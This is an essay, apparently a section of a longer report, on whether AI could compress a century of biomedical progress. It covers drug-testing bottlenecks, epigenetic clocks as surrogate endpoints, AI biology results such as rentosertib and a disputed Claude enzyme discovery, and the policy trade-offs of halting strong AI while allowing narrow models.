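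A century of ordinary progress would leave life expectancy far short of 150. If death rates at every age fell by 1.5 per cent a year, as they did for Western European women in late middle age between 1992 and 2019, a hundred years would add about 18 years of life. Adding 70 years would require cutting death rates nearly 400-fold. To reach 150, the century of progress that Amodei wants to compress would therefore have to include a breakthrough against ageing itself. But if people gained even those 18 years within a single decade, life expectancy would rise by 1.8 years per calendar year, well above escape velocity during that decade.

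### The years that testing takes

Suppose designing a drug takes 4 years and testing it takes 10. If AI makes design ten times faster, the total falls from 14 years to 10.4. Even instant design would leave 10 years of testing. De Grey's argument depends on a series of therapies, each better than the last, so the table also shows how many complete rounds of design and testing would fit into the thirty years he thought the first generation would add.

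| What changes | Design | Testing | Total | Complete rounds in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 10 years | 14 years | 2 |
| Design ten times faster | 0.4 years | 10 years | 10.4 years | 2 |
| Instant design | 0 years | 10 years | 10 years | 3 |
| Design ten times faster, testing twice as fast | 0.4 years | 5 years | 5.4 years | 5 |
| Design ten times faster, testing in one year | 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 21 |

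Researchers can start on the next drug before they finish testing the previous one, so the real number of rounds would be somewhat higher. They could also test many more drugs at once. But only the last row gives the tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects, and that speed-up requires trials that take a year.

He suggested just that in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, guessing that trials might take one year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 90 per cent of drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10 to 50 per cent, a company that tested five unrelated drugs would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success, up from 41 per cent. But it would still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for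 each drug to act.

Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, uses osteoporosis as her test case. Researchers can predict unusually well which drugs will strengthen people's bones, because rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after the menopause. About 84 per cent of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 per cent for all diseases. Yet companies have only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development. Even with good predictions, a trial costs $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare and it has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years.

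Amodei answers that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. He cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. Those trials could be short partly because enough volunteers caught the virus within months to give a clear result, whereas ageing kills slowly. Still, he is right that a large effect shows sooner. In the last section's example, 1,500 men aged 70 take a drug that halves the death rate and another 1,500 take a placebo. Within two years, about 71 men in the placebo group and 36 in the treated group would die, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Among men aged 50, the figures would be only 13 and 7, which could easily be chance. A trial in middle-aged people, who would have the most years to gain, would therefore have to be much longer or larger.

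By June 2026 Amodei was paying more attention to regulators. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug usually takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American and European systems, and warned that without reform AI would "simply jam or overload" them. He wants agencies to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests, and existing patient data in place of some control groups. Teslo recommends Australia's rules, under which an ethics committee can approve most early trials and the researchers only have to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told her that Australian sites start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as American sites do.

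In September Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". His 2024 forecast counted from the arrival of powerful AI, so the newer one leaves little time for powerful AI to arrive.

### A faster measure of ageing

Researchers would not have to wait for patients to die if they had a good surrogate endpoint, a measurement that reliably predicts whether patients will live longer or stay healthier. Amodei thinks such a measure may be what research on ageing needs most. He adds that it must still predict these outcomes when people try to improve their scores. Grey hair would be a poor measure, for example, because people can dye it without living longer.

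The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA. In 2013 the geneticist Steve Horvath published one that used 353 places in the genome and was typically wrong by less than four years. A clock that estimated everyone's age perfectly would be useless for this purpose, since it would measure only how long each person had lived. Researchers therefore designed later clocks to predict illness and death, and some do so fairly well.

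A treatment based on a good prediction can still do harm. In the 1980s doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a sign of danger, so they prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. When researchers ran a large trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on the placebo.

The clocks also disagree. In an American trial, healthy adults cut their calories by about 12 per cent for two years. One clock showed that they were ageing 2 to 3 per cent more slowly, while two others showed no clear change. Nobody can say which was right, because the participants were too young for many of them to die during the trial. To validate a clock, researchers need a treatment that lengthens human life, to check whether the clock detects the effect, and they don't have one yet. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis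 trials, even though effective drugs and finished trials already existed.

AI could help by searching old trial data for better measures, but the same shortage limits it too. In a debate staged by the magazine The Argument, one speaker objected that language models are good at tasks with checkable answers, while curing cancer involves many tasks without them. The problem is worse for ageing, because it might take fifty years to check, and so reward, a model's prediction of which drug would help people live to 120.

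### What AI had done in biology by late 2026

The most advanced evidence comes from rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein it targets and to design the drug. In a trial of 71 patients that Insilico published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after twelve weeks, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 less. Each of these groups had fewer than twenty people. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from target to molecule. By 2025 it had spent more than three years testing the drug in people, and larger trials were still to come.

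In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences reported work closer to ageing. They had trained a small language model on protein data and used it to redesign two of the four proteins that Yamanaka's genes produce. In laboratory dishes, the new versions raised the signs of reprogramming more than fiftyfold compared with the natural proteins. The experiment tested whether the proteins could turn cells into stem cells, not whether they could make an animal live longer. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and has invested in Retro.

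General models are improving at similar tasks. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two of the company's models, with little human help, designed proteins to stick to 15 chosen targets. More than a fifth of the designs worked, with success rates ranging from zero to 90 per cent depending on the target. But the head of the drug company Eli Lilly found AI "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology or chemistry, according to *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026).

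Anthropic made a bolder claim on 23 September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Its biologists had asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Amodei wrote that the company suspected it had found a new mechanism for editing genes.

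Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively for that work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with the model.

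If Claude drew on the Copenhagen work, Anthropic's result is poor evidence that AI can make discoveries on its own. If it did not, two groups found the same thing independently, and Claude took 21 hours to do a search that Anthropic says can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. That is 32 times as fast as a four-week search. Either way, nobody knows what the enzymes do. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary, and said they did not demonstrate gene editing. Anthropic had not published them in a peer-reviewed journal. Biologists now have to work out what the enzymes do in the laboratory, which is the kind of work Amodei expects to remain slow.

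### Whether the hope of longer life protects AI

In 2024 Amodei wrote that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits "seems inevitable", because market forces drive them. The promise of cures adds a moral reason to build AI. The Center for Humane Technology, a critic of the technology industry, says this makes anyone who wants to slow AI down appear to be letting people die. The physician Emilia Javorsky, a guest on Your Undivided Attention's *AI and Cancer*, thinks AI can transform medicine but that companies are using a false promise to justify a race.

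This hope probably makes a halt harder, whether or not it is justified. It appeals most to people who are old or ill, and many heads of government are old. But people do not always put a cure first. *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, in The Atlantic, is by Emma Pierson, a computer scientist with a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, yet he still asks for a slower pace. Societies have also refused medical benefits, as when ethics boards blocked vaccine challenge trials during the pandemic.

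The strength of the moral argument depends on how much a halt would harm patients. In the example above, strong AI cuts 3.6 years from a drug's design. If governments stopped strong AI for good, a drug that people could design without it would arrive at most 3.6 years later, while a drug that only strong AI could design would never arrive. Amodei's case for powerful AI is largely a bet that many of the most important treatments either require it or would take people most of a century to develop without it.

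### Biological AI without strong AI

Governments that halted strong AI could still allow narrow systems, which do one kind of task. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes how a group led by one of CRISPR's inventors used narrow AI to design a new enzyme that cuts DNA. Rentosertib and the redesigned Yamanaka proteins also came from narrow systems.

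If narrow AI made design only three times faster, a drug with 10 years of testing would take 11.3 years, less than a year longer than with strong AI. If governments also halved the testing time, the drug would take 6.3 years, about four years less than with strong AI under today's rules. Strong AI's advantage is proportionally larger when testing is very short. With one-year trials, a drug would take 1.4 years with strong AI and 2.3 with narrow AI.

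Amodei objects that this treats AI as a tool for analysing data, whereas he has in mind a virtual biologist that runs the whole project and invents new methods. A narrow system cannot do that work, such as deciding that everyone has misunderstood the cause of Alzheimer's disease or thinking of a better way to measure ageing. People would still have to do it at their own speed, with better tools.

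A halt that exempted biology models would also need careful rules. Evo 2, a model released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from many species. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that took about 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, although Evo 2 is clearly not a strong AI. Governments that wanted its successors would have to exempt them from the limit and check that nobody used the exemption to train something more general. They would also have to monitor how people used the models, since one that can design a useful enzyme might help someone design a more dangerous virus.
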